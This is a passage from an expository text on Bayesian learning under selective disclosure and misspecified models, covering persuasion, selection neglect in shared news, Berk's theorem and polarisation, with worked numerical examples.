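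The learner subtracts the expected bias from whatever the source sends. If the source normally picks readings three points too high, the learner hears 10 and concludes 7. The source then cannot move the learner's estimate on average, but it has to keep exaggerating because the learner will subtract three points either way. When the source has many readings to choose from, even a slight difference between its preferences and the learner's leads it to send an extreme one. This leaves both worse off, because extreme readings are often a less precise guide to the truth than the central ones the source could have sent.

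The loss of precision depends on how common extreme readings are. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the most extreme of a very large number is still a precise guide once the learner has corrected for its bias, so a sufficiently well-informed expert is worth hearing however partisan. The Laplace distribution has fatter tails. If a randomly chosen reading from it has a variance of 2, the most extreme of a very large number has a variance of about 1.6, so the expert's message is only slightly more precise than a single random reading. A like-minded friend who knows the truth and sends whichever of two readings is closer to it does better, with a variance of 0.5. A learner may therefore have good reason to prefer like-minded sources, even if they have no wish to hear agreeable things and are not mistaken about the other sources.

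Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a source that can commit in advance to a rule for choosing which reading to send, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might. The source then gains nothing by exaggerating, because the learner would adjust for any bias in the rule, so it chooses the rule that conveys the most information. For common distributions and enough readings, that rule is to send the most representative reading.

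### The prosecutor and the judge

A learner does not always benefit when the source commits to a rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and in the model she convicts.) The prosecutor must by law report the full result of the investigation, but he chooses which tests to order and which questions to ask.

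With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent, and clears the other 40. After an incriminating report, the probability of guilt is exactly one half, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

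This is consistent with the rule that posteriors must average to the prior, since 60% of reports leave her at 0.5 and 40% leave her at 0, and the average is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a source that can design any investigation can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. Confidence above one half would win the prosecutor no extra convictions, and any confidence below it loses him the case, so he designs the investigation to leave the judge at one half as often as possible and at zero otherwise.

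To find the highest expected payoff a source can achieve, we can plot its payoff against the learner's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, like a string pulled tight over it. The curve's height at the prior is that maximum. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. If the curve is no higher than the graph at the prior, the source gains nothing from persuasion.

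The judge's probabilities are accurate. When she puts guilt at 50%, half of those defendants are guilty, and she is never confident of anything false. The 1/k bound also holds. An incriminating report multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, from 3:7 to 1:1, so the prosecutor can incriminate at most three sevenths of innocent defendants, and he incriminates exactly that share. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt to convict, the odds would have to rise 21-fold, so he could incriminate at most one innocent defendant in 21. She would then convict about 33 people in 100, of whom about three would be innocent.

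The prosecutor has made the investigation worthless to the judge. If she acquitted everyone, she would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows his reports, she is still right in only 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. A full investigation would have let her get all 100 right, but he kept her ignorant in the cases where knowing the truth would have led her to acquit, so she convicts 30 innocent people.

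The prosecutor can influence the judge because he chooses what to investigate before anyone knows the answer. A 2009 draft by Kamenica and Gentzkow contrasts him with the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, who already know the truth and may withhold it but not lie about it. Unravelling does not limit the prosecutor, because he has no hidden facts for the judge to infer. The model fits a firm that stages a public taste test against a rival better than it fits a newspaper editor looking through the day's stories. It also assumes that the prosecutor can design any investigation he likes, including one that wrongly points to guilt for exactly three sevenths of innocent defendants.

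### When a weak argument counts against its claim

People sometimes think less of a position after hearing a weak defence of it, and this can be a sound inference. Milgrom considers a salesman who has many facts about a product but time to present only a few. In equilibrium he presents the best ones, and the buyer concludes that none of the others is better than the worst of those presented. If the facts presented are weak, the buyer can therefore infer that the rest are weak too.

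A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose any fact bearing on a hypothesis H gives it strong support, weak support or none. These three kinds of fact turn up with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if H is true, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if H is false. A learner who starts by giving H a probability of 50% and comes across a weakly supporting fact at random should raise that probability to 57%, because such facts are 4/3 times as common when H is true as when it is false.

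Now suppose that an advocate of H has examined n facts and presents the best. The best is weak if none of the n is strong and at least one is weak. For ten facts, the probability of this is

0.7¹⁰ − 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 if H is true, and 0.9¹⁰ − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.343 if H is false

The same weak fact now has a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 12 against H, and the learner drops from 50% to 8%. Even when the advocate has only two facts to choose from, the learner drops slightly, to 47%. A strong fact still helps the advocate of H, but it raises the learner to only 60%, compared with 75% if the learner had found it by chance.

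The advocate was still right to speak. If the learner knows that the advocate examined ten facts, silence would mean that all ten were useless, which would lower the learner's confidence to about 0.1%. A weak argument lowers the learner's confidence below the prior, but silence would lower it further. If the learner doubts that the advocate has looked into the matter at all, silence becomes safer, as it is for Dye's managers, and a shrewd advocate will withhold weak arguments.

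All of this depends on the learner being right about how the advocate selects evidence. If a friend casually mentions a fact that mildly supports a claim, and the learner mistakes it for the best of ten carefully chosen facts, the learner will treat it as strong evidence against the claim.

Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, finds a similar effect when a source influences what people remember, for example through advertising or political stories that make some experiences easier to recall. Suppose a voter has one relevant memory, which has an 80% chance of pointing to the truth. A campaign against immigration has made the voter 90% likely to recall the memory if it is unfavourable to immigration, but only 10% likely if it is favourable. A voter who knows this and recalls nothing should think that the memory was probably favourable. The voter's confidence that immigration is harmful then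 falls from 50% to 26%.

People with many memories are more vulnerable. Leung's voters know how the campaign affects recall but may not know how many memories they have. Someone with an unusually large number will recall many unfavourable ones and take this as a sign that immigration is harmful, when the real reason is that they have so many memories. If the manipulation is strong enough, such a person can become almost certain of something false. The average posterior still equals the prior, because people with so many memories are rare. Gao's sources exploit the same weakness, since in both models the learner knows how the evidence is selected but not how much there was to select from.

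### Competing sources

One traditional answer to selective advocacy is to hear the other side. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works if sources can withhold facts but cannot forge them. A learner who understands the sources' motives and knows what there is to disclose may not need competition, because unravelling leads even a single source to disclose what it knows. Competition is not generally enough for a less capable learner, but if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, the learner may need little or no sophistication.

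Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* summarises the main condition, which is that whatever the truth is, some source must want the learner to know it. Suppose that a naive buyer always assumes an unlabelled box holds 50 apples, and that both the seller and a rival know the real number. The seller will reveal the number if it is 70, and the rival will reveal it if it is 30. Either way, the buyer learns the truth without thinking about anyone's motives. A second seller with the same interests would not help, because neither seller would reveal that the box holds 30. The same is true of the residents of Davis's Green city, who all leave out the same facts.

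The condition fails if neither side wants to reveal a fact, or if the side that wants to reveal it does not have it. It also requires that both sides' disclosures reach the learner. A naive buyer who hears only from the seller again believes that every unlabelled box holds 50 apples.

Adding sources can even leave the learner worse informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when people have different priors, each expects better information to bring the other's opinion closer to their own, on average. A source that has to pay to disclose its evidence will therefore expect other sources to partly correct the learner, and may decide not to disclose. If enough sources withhold evidence for this reason, the learner can end up knowing less than a single source would have revealed. If sources instead have to pay to hide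 evidence, each expects the others' evidence to undo part of what it gains by hiding its own, so under some conditions it reveals more than it would alone.

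## Proofs that a small error about the selection can lead to certainty in a falsehood

The judge who faces the prosecutor knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The 1/k bound no longer holds for a learner who has the selection rule slightly wrong and gives the true rule zero probability, and more evidence can make the error worse.

### Berk's theorem

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) studied what a learner comes to believe when none of their hypotheses describes the process that produces the data. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts the messages the learner receives, even if that hypothesis is false.

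To make "best predicts" exact, let s(x) be the long-run share of messages that are of kind x, and let P(x | θ) be the probability that the learner thinks such a message would have if hypothesis θ were true. The score of θ is

score(θ) = Σ s(x) × log P(x | θ)

Statisticians call this score the expected log likelihood. The Bayesian eventually becomes certain of the hypothesis with the highest score. The state of the world affects the score only through s(x), which describes the evidence the source passes on, not all the evidence it had.

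When the messages are independent draws, each message x adds log [P(x | θ₁) / P(x | θ₂)] to the log odds of θ₁ against θ₂. By the law of large numbers, n messages add about n times the difference between the two hypotheses' scores. If θ₁ has the higher score, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with n, so any prior that did not exclude θ₁ eventually stops mattering.

No set of predictions can score higher than one that matches s(x) exactly. If one of the learner's hypotheses matches it, the learner settles on that hypothesis, which is the case the earlier convergence theorems cover. Otherwise the learner settles on the hypothesis whose score is closest to the perfect score. The gap between the two scores is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a similar result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* for learners with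 far richer sets of hypotheses.

Two false hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands Heads either one third or two thirds of the time, when it is actually fair. Each Heads doubles the odds in favor of two thirds and each Tails halves them, so the odds wander at random, and the learner keeps switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Berk gave an example showing that the posterior need not converge when the model is wrong.

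### Dropping some of the Heads

Suppose a coin lands Heads with probability p, which is more than one half. A source reports every Tails but drops a share d of the Heads. The learner thinks the source reports everything, and wants to know whether the coin's chance of Heads is p or 1 − p.

Each reported Heads multiplies the odds in favour of p by p/(1 − p), and each reported Tails divides them by the same amount, so the learner ends up on the side with more reports. For every flip of the coin, the source reports p(1 − d) Heads and 1 − p Tails on average. The learner goes wrong when the Tails outnumber the Heads:

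p(1 − d) < 1 − p, or d > 1 − (1 − p)/p

For the coin that lands Heads two thirds of the time, this means dropping more than half the Heads. If the source drops 60% of them, 300 flips yield about 80 reported Heads and 100 reported Tails, and the learner becomes nearly certain of the wrong coin, with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the source drops 40%, the learner sees about 120 Heads and 100 Tails and reaches the same odds in favor of the right coin.

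| Chance of Heads | Share of Heads the source must exceed to mislead | Share that exactly imitates the opposite coin |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 33% | 56% |
| 67% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 98.99% (98 in 99) | 99.99% |

Strong evidence is harder to suppress than weak evidence. If a coin lands Heads 99% of the time, a source that drops nine tenths of the Heads still reports about ten Heads for every Tails. But if the coin lands Heads 51% of the time, a source that drops just one Heads in 20 will eventually convince the learner that the coin favours Tails.

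The learner who considers only two coins can still identify the right one if the source drops some Heads. A learner who thinks the chance of Heads might be any number between 0 and 1 gets it wrong if the source drops any, because this learner becomes certain that the chance equals the share of Heads among the reports. If the source drops a tenth of the Heads from a coin that lands Heads two-thirds of the time, the learner becomes certain that the chance is 64%.

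### Friends who pass on one side

People seldom believe that everyone tells them everything. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023) considers a learner who makes a much smaller error. The learner knows which friends are one-sided and which side each is on, but slightly underestimates how often friends have any news to share.

The world is in one of two states. For example, the effects of global warming either have begun or have not. In each period, everyone independently receives a piece of news with probability γ. The news points to the true state with probability q, which is more than one half. Bowen and colleagues call q information quality. Unselective friends pass on whatever they receive. "Dogmatic" friends pass on news for one side and otherwise stay silent. Nobody can forge news, and the learner sees any news of their own directly.

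As with Dye's managers, silence may mean either no news or unwelcome news. Silence from a friend who shares only news for the false side is therefore evidence for the truth, with a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − γ) + γq] / [(1 − γ) + γ(1 − q)]

If q is 0.54 and friends receive news in 95% of periods, this ratio is 1.16, almost as high as the 1.17 for an actual piece of news. A learner who thinks friends receive news only half as often as they do puts the ratio at 1.05, because they are too ready to believe that a quiet friend had no news. This is a form of selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence, wholly or partly, as a random sample.

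Bowen and colleagues first consider a learner who has the right value of γ. Whatever mix of friends the learner has, the average posterior equals the prior, and in the long run the learner becomes certain of the truth, though one-sided friends make this take longer.

With the wrong γ, the average posterior can differ from the prior after a single period, even if the learner has equal numbers of one-sided friends on each side. Suppose a learner gives state A a probability of 70% and has two friends, one who shares only news for A and one who shares only news for B. If news always arrives and is right two thirds of the time, and the learner ignores silence entirely, their average confidence in A rises to 70.8%. Because A is probably true, the friend on A's side has news to share more often, and the learner overlooks what the other friend's silence implies. This reinforces the learner's prior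 belief a little, as in confirmation bias. With balanced friends, the effect disappears as news accumulates, and the learner still finds the truth.

### The quality threshold

Bowen and colleagues prove that for a learner who underestimates γ and has more one-sided friends on one side than the other, there is a threshold for the news quality q, between one half and one. If q is above the threshold, the learner becomes certain of the truth. If q is below it, then with probability 1 the learner becomes certain of whatever most of their one-sided friends favour, whether it is true or false.

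The threshold is easy to derive for a learner who ignores silence altogether. Suppose that F friends share only news for the false side, T friends share only news for the true side, and n friends share everything. Counting the learner's own news, n + 1 people supply unselected news. For each piece of news a person might receive, the expected number of items that reach the learner is

true side: (n + 1)q + Tq

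false side: (n + 1)(1 − q) + F(1 − q)

Every item has the same strength, so the side with more items wins. The true side has more if

q > (1 + n + F) / (2 + 2n + F + T)

In one simulation by Bowen and colleagues, Bob has 24 friends on the false side, 16 on the true side and 16 who share everything. If Bob ignored his friends' silence, his threshold would be 41/74, or about 0.554.

Suppose that the news is right 54% of the time and people receive it in 95% of periods. Each period, Bob then gets about 17.9 items supporting the falsehood and 16.9 supporting the truth. The extra item multiplies his odds for the falsehood by about 1.17 each period, so they typically reach 5 to 1 after ten periods, 2,700 to 1 after fifty and several million to one after a hundred.

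More information makes this worse because it comes in the same proportions. Bob's own news is unselected and points the right way on average, but every period also brings a slightly larger surplus of items favoring the wrong side. Over a short run he might happen to hear mostly items favoring the truth, but over a long run the luck averages out, his prior stops mattering, and the surplus determines what he believes.

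### How small the error can be

A learner who ignores silence is making a large mistake. But Bowen and colleagues prove that any underestimate of γ, however slight, leaves some range of quality in which the learner goes wrong. Their formula gives these thresholds for Bob, whose friends actually receive news in 95% of periods:

| How often Bob thinks friends receive news, compared with the truth | Quality below which he becomes certain of the falsehood |
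|---|---|
| Almost never (he ignores silence) | 55.4% |
| Half as often | 53.0% |
| 90% as often | 50.7% |
| 99% as often | 50.07% |
| As often as they do | None |

The case of news that is right barely more than half the time shows why a range always remains. Bob's 24 false-side friends and 16 true-side friends each have something to share in nearly half of all periods, so he receives about 3.8 more false-side items than true-side ones per period, on average. If he knew the right γ, what he inferred from his friends' silence would cancel the whole surplus. If his estimate of γ is 10% too low, he cancels only about 3.1 items and is left with 0.7. Making the news still weaker doesn't shrink this leftover, but it shrinks the surplus of true items from unselected news, which goes to zero as q approaches one half, so the leftover is larger once q is close enough to one half.

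So a tiny misperception can lead to certainty in a falsehood only if the news is almost uninformative. Someone who is off by 10% about their friends, and whose news is right 55% of the time, will still learn the truth. The result is most worrying for subjects on which each item of news carries very little information, or for people who make the larger mistake of ignoring silence. Laboratory experiments by the economist Benjamin Enke, covered in a later section, suggest that many people do ignore it.

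A small error can do more harm when it makes missing evidence look conclusive. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, considers people who decide one after another, for example, whether to buy a product. Each has some private information and sees a selected record of earlier decisions, because a website may display purchases more often than refusals. People who know the display rule can correct for it. If the site displays 80% of purchases and 20% of refusals, and a visitor sees 80 purchases and 20 refusals, there were probably about 100 of each. If the site always displays a purchase by the previous visitor, a blank space means that the previous visitor did not buy. Zhao proves that, under fairly broad conditions, people who correct this way eventually choose correctly.

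A visitor who thinks the site displays 79% of purchases when it displays 80% will miscount only slightly. But suppose visitors think the site always displays a certain purchase, and it occasionally fails to. They will take the blank space as proof that someone decided not to buy, and some will then make the wrong choice themselves. Zhao shows that for any margin of error, however small, there are two display rules that differ by less than that margin, and people would learn under either one if they knew the site was using it. If they think the site uses one when it uses the other, mistakes continue indefinitely. Zhao does not rule out that people could still learn under a particular display rule if their errors about it were small enough.

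### Changing the friends or the news

Bob learns the truth in the long run if his one-sided friends are balanced and the news is right more than half the time. With 20 friends on each side, the errors he makes about their silence cancel out.

Adding unselective friends also helps, but it may take many. If Bob ignores silence and the news is right 54% of the time, he needs at least 30 unselective friends, instead of 16, to offset his 24 false-side and 16 true-side friends. If the news is right 52% of the time, he needs 80. Increasing all three groups in proportion makes things slightly worse, because the person's own news, which is unselected, then counts for less. For someone who ignores silence and has 6 false-side friends, 4 true-side friends and 4 unselective ones, multiplying every group by four raises the threshold from 0.550 to 0.554.

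Bowen and colleagues suggest that news aggregators could help by improving the quality of each item. Imagine a service that waits for three pieces of news and then passes on only which side had the majority. If each piece is right 54% of the time, the majority is right

0.54³ + 3 × 0.54² × 0.46 ≈ 0.56

of the time. If everyone gets news in this form, Bob is above his threshold of 0.554 and learns the truth, even though he and his friends have far fewer items and the service has thrown away some of the information. A Bayesian who knew the selection rule would have no use for such a summary in the long run. Bob benefits because better items leave his false-side friends with less to share. Bowen and colleagues' general formula for how many items to combine is cautious and would call for more than 250 here, but in this case three are enough.

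Better news can increase polarisation. Suppose 80 people in 100 are certain of a falsehood and 20 are certain of the truth. If an improvement in quality takes 30 of the 80 over their thresholds, they become certain of the truth and the society splits evenly. Bowen and colleagues measure polarisation as four times the product of the two groups' shares, so it rises from 0.64 to its maximum of 1. Further improvement would reduce it.

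Other mistakes about silence have similar effects. A learner who thinks friends receive news more often than they do treats silence as stronger evidence than it is and, if the news is poor enough, becomes certain of the side that fewer one-sided friends support. A learner may also mistake some one-sided friends for unselective ones, or misjudge how strongly friends favour one side when they share news. Bowen and colleagues think this last mistake is likely with social media feeds, because few users know how the algorithms choose. Poor news drives the learner towards the side that most one-sided sources favour if those sources are more biased than the learner believes, and towards the other side if they are less biased.

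Bowen and colleagues treat fake news as news of low quality that people believe to be of high quality. In their model this misleads people only in combination with one-sided sharing. Someone who hears everything and overrates its quality will become confident too quickly, but the majority of items still points to the truth. (The model assumes that even this news is right slightly more than half the time, so it does not cover a campaign of consistent lies.)

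### Climate opinion in the United States

Bowen and colleagues apply the model to Gallup surveys that asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought so. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans did.

Bowen and colleagues' simulation has 10,000 Democrats and 10,000 Republicans, who all start out undecided. Each has four unselective friends, six one-sided friends on their party's side and four on the other. Everyone thinks friends receive news 90% as often as they do. In the simulated world, the effects of warming have begun, and the simulation runs for 50 periods of about half a year each. The share of Democrats who are more than 50% confident that the effects have begun rises quickly, while the share of Republicans falls slowly, as in the surveys.

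The two parties' opinions diverged faster after about 2011, when the use of social media was growing rapidly. To imitate that growth, Bowen and colleagues give everyone four times as many friends halfway through. The Democrats then finish at about 80%, close to their real figure, and the Republicans at about 40%, well above theirs. Bowen and colleagues suggest that something else contributed to the fall among Republicans.

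The simulation shows that a small misperception could produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence that one did. Bowen and colleagues tried several sizes of friendship group and levels of quality, and chose the combination that best matched the surveys. They also set the starting point to 46% by hand. Most importantly, by their own formula, the quality they chose means that each item of climate news pointed to the truth only about 50.4% of the time. They argue, plausibly, that campaigns by fossil-fuel interests lowered the quality of the available information, but 50.4% is barely better than chance. If people neglect silence more than Bowen and colleagues assumed, the news would not have to be so poor to produce the same pattern.

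### Whether the learner would notice

A careful reasoner might discover an error of this kind by checking whether the favoured hypothesis predicts the data well. Bayes' rule alone will not reveal the error, as the example of the Heads-only reporter showed.

The check would work for Bob, because he knows which friends are unselective and could count how often they speak. Over 50 periods he expects about 684 messages from these 16 friends and receives about 760, a gap of more than seven standard deviations. In the version of the simulation with better news, his confidence in the truth would typically have fallen only from 50% to about 45% by then. Bowen and colleagues concede that their results may not hold if people learn the true γ, but reply that in experiments people continue to neglect selection even after reminders and feedback. That evidence is about humans rather than ideal Bayesians.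 *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) classes the model, along with confirmation bias, as a departure from standard Bayesian updating.

Still, Bob might never do the counting. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies people who ignore whatever their mistaken model implies is irrelevant. Bob is sure that he knows γ, and an unselective friend is equally likely to be silent whichever state is true. He therefore thinks the number of times such friends speak is irrelevant to his question, and has no reason to record it.

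*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives the learner a rival model to compare with the current one. The learner switches when the rival has made the data sufficiently more probable than the current model has. Ba proves that the learner can keep a wrong model against every possible rival, including the true one, only if the wrong model comes to fit the observed data perfectly and the learner starts with beliefs close to the ones that fit. Bob's model does not fit perfectly, so he would abandon it if he ever compared it with the right one.

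Some wrong models fit the learner's evidence perfectly, and the learner's own choices can contribute to this by limiting what they see. In one of Ba's examples, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it, so they never see the returns that would prove them wrong. Extreme optimists invest and gradually learn that they were wrong.

A source can also produce a perfect fit by dropping exactly three quarters of the Heads from a coin that lands Heads two thirds of the time. The reports then contain one Heads for every two Tails, as a complete record of the opposite coin would. If the source drops some other share, the learner who considers only two coins could notice that the proportions look wrong, but the learner who allows for any chance of Heads could not. An even mix of Heads and Tails might be a full report on a fair coin, a report on a two-thirds coin with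 half the Heads missing, or a report on a 99% coin with 98 in 99 Heads missing. The reports are equally probable in all three cases, so the learner cannot tell which is right, however many reports arrive.

A learner who gave all three explanations some probability would avoid false certainty, but would never find out the truth from these reports alone. To make progress, the learner would need other information, such as the total number of flips or reports from a second source that leaves out different flips. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. People with the same prior and no mistaken assumptions still end up disagreeing, because they cannot tell noise in others' messages from real differences in the evidence.

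## Models of learning whom to trust while learning what is true

Bob, the learner with one-sided friends, reached a false belief because he was certain of a slightly wrong model of them. A more cautious learner is unsure whether the source is honest as well as whether the claim is true, and updates its beliefs about both together. Such a learner can avoid becoming certain of a falsehood but may still become confident of one, and two such learners can disagree forever despite seeing the same evidence.

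### Updating on a claim and its source together

Suppose a learner gives claim A a probability of 50% and thinks the source is honest with probability 90%. An honest source looks into the matter afresh for each report and is right 80% of the time. A dishonest source always says that A is true. After n reports of A in a row, the four possibilities have these weights:

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
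| Honest source | 0.45 × 0.8ⁿ | 0.45 × 0.2ⁿ |
| Dishonest source | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability of A is the sum of the left column, and the probability that the source is honest is the sum of the top row, each divided by the total.

| Reports of A in a row | Probability that A is true | Probability that the source is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
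| 10 | 66% | 33% |
| 20 | 52% | 5% |

The learner's belief peaks after three reports and then drifts back towards 50%. An honest source should make a mistake one time in five, so the learner grows suspicious as the unbroken run continues, as did the learner who allowed a 1% chance of a Heads-only reporter. A learner who trusted the source completely would have reached odds of a million to one by the tenth report.

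A contrary report can strengthen belief in A. If the source says A three times and then says that A is false, the learner knows that the source is honest, because a dishonest source would never say that. The learner can then count all four reports as honest evidence, and the probability of A rises from 84% to 94%.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give two examples of evidence that becomes less convincing as it accumulates. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, and is impressed by a candidate with a few papers in it. If the candidate had 2,000 papers there, the president would doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, detecting radioactive residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, but detecting it everywhere in the country suggests faulty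 detectors.

### A source that imitates an honest one

The dishonest source could be detected because it was too consistent. Suppose instead that it says A at random 80% of the time, whether or not A is true. An honest source would say A equally often if A were true.

If A is false and the source is dishonest, about 80% of a long series of reports will say A. The learner can rule out the possibility that A is false and the source is honest, because such a source would have said A only 20% of the time. The other three possibilities all predict 80%, so their weights stay in proportion to their priors. A is true in two of them, with weights of 0.45 and 0.05, and false in the third, with a weight of 0.05. The learner's belief in A therefore settles at 0.50/0.55, or about 91%, and more reports will not change it.

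Such reports fail the identifiability condition in Doob's theorem, because a world where A is true and a world where it is false can produce the same mix of reports. If the learner starts with a 50% belief in A and a probability h that the source is honest, belief in A settles at 1/(2 − h). This is 67% when h is 50% and 99% when h is 99%.

The 1/k bound still holds on average over the learner's prior. The learner's odds on A have risen from 1:1 to 10:1, which can happen in at most a tenth of the cases where A is false. It happens in exactly a tenth, because the learner gives the source a one-in-ten chance of being dishonest. But if the source really is dishonest, this rise is certain.

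More reports of the same kind cannot help this learner, but checking what the source says about questions with known answers might. This fails if the source takes care to be accurate wherever people can check. A later section covers simulations of users who suspect a chatbot of agreeing with them. Those simulated users also update their beliefs about the source and the claim together.

### Lasting disagreement from small doubts

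Suppose another learner hears the same reports but starts out only 10% confident that the source is honest. This learner's belief in A settles at 53%, while the first learner's settles at 91%. Their disagreement about A never goes away, even though both expect 80% of future reports to say A.

It might seem that such disagreements should shrink to nothing as people become surer of what the evidence means. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that they need not. In their main example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each of which is an *a* or a *b*. If f_A and f_B are the probability densities that a person assigned beforehand to each possible long-run share of *a* signals in the two states, then once they have seen the share s,

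posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × f_A(s) / f_B(s)

Suppose the first person is almost sure that the signals match the state about 70% of the time, and the second that they match it about 72% of the time. Each also allows a tiny probability that the signals match the state at some other rate, and spreads that probability evenly over all rates. The first person starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A, and the second with 2/3.

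If the share of *a* signals turns out to be 70%, the first person, who expected this, becomes nearly certain of state A. The second person did not expect it and attributes it to the leftover possibility, under which that share is equally probable in both states, so they go back to 2/3. If the share is 72%, the second person becomes nearly certain and the first goes back to 1/3. Whatever the share, they end up at least a third apart, however tiny the leftover probability is. Both expect this beforehand, because each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

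Unlike the learners in Berk's theorem, neither of these people has ruled out what actually happens. But the example depends on very fine distinctions, such as telling a rate of 70% from one of 72%, which takes several thousand signals to do reliably. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate. The result also depends on how quickly the probability of surprising rates falls off. In one standard family of cases, disagreement persists if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Larger doubts about whether a source is honest will divide people much sooner.

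### Trusting sources that agree

People can come to trust different sources even if they start out trusting them equally. Suppose two sources, X and Y, are each equally likely to be reliable, meaning always right, or to guess by tossing a coin. One learner thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and another thinks it is 20% likely. X says the claim is true and Y says it is false.

The two reports cancel out, so neither learner changes their mind about the claim, but both change how much they trust the sources. The first learner's trust in X rises from 50% to 53%, and their trust in Y falls to 13%. The second learner's figures are reversed. X and Y then disagree about an unrelated question on which both learners are undecided. The first learner now gives X's answer a probability of 70%, and the second gives it 30%. Both have heard the same four reports and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

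In this model, a single report could not have moved the learners' beliefs in opposite directions. Even a learner who distrusts a source thinks it is at worst guessing, so its report moves everyone's belief in the same direction, if only slightly. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if they hear conflicting reports and trust the sources differently.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this kind of reasoning in a 2006 model of media bias, in which people judge an outlet's quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang point out in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2024) that the earlier model is essentially static and does not explain why such differences in trust last. In their model, a learner faces a long series of questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud occurred in an election. The learner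 never finds out the answers, but forms a rough opinion on each question and judges sources by how well their reports match it.

The learner's opinions have a correlation of a with the truth and b with the conservative position. A source's reports have a correlation of α with the truth and β with the conservative position. The correlation between the learner's opinions and the source's reports is then aα + bβ. The learner is sure that their own opinions have no political slant, so they attribute all of this correlation to the source's accuracy and divide it by a:

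perceived accuracy = α + (b/a) × β

For a learner whose opinions have a correlation of 0.10 with the truth and 0.08 with the conservative position, three sources might look like this:

| Source | Actual accuracy (α) | Conservative slant (β) | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Liberal | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.26 |

The learner trusts the conservative source more than the far more accurate neutral one, and concludes that the liberal source tends to report the opposite of the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues describe this as a small bias with large effects. The bias is small in absolute terms but nearly as large as the accuracy of the learner's own opinions. If those opinions had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the conservative source's perceived accuracy would be only 0.41. The model therefore applies best to subjects on which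 people can work out very little for themselves.

Access to more sources can make these learners disagree more. Suppose there is a liberal, a neutral and a conservative source. If each learner can follow only one, those with slight biases all choose the neutral source, because it is closest to their own opinions, and so they agree. If they can follow all three, slightly conservative learners can mix neutral and conservative reports to match their own slant exactly, and slightly liberal learners can do the same with neutral and liberal reports, so the two groups end up disagreeing. The disagreement is small if their biases are small. Access to all three sources reduces disagreement among learners with somewhat larger biases, who would otherwise have followed only a partisan source.

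Learners can also go wrong by judging new outlets against familiar ones whose slant they have misjudged. *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) models a learner who is certain of such a mistaken view. Suppose the learner thinks a familiar outlet is neutral when it leans one point to the right, and suppose the outlet's random errors are as large as the normal variation in the events it covers. The learner notices that its reports are further to the right than expected, and attributes half of the gap to random errors and half to events having really been more favourable to the right. They will then see every new outlet as half a point further to the left than it is, however long they follow it. This could help explain the hostile media effect, the finding that partisans on both sides think the same coverage is biased against them.

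### Moving apart on shared evidence

If two Bayesians agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer to a yes-or-no question, they multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so they cannot move in opposite directions. *Bayesian Polarization* describes a 2013 theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that extends this to questions with any finite number of ordered answers, such as how high a tax should be. Shared evidence still cannot shift one person's probabilities towards the high answers and the other's towards the low ones.

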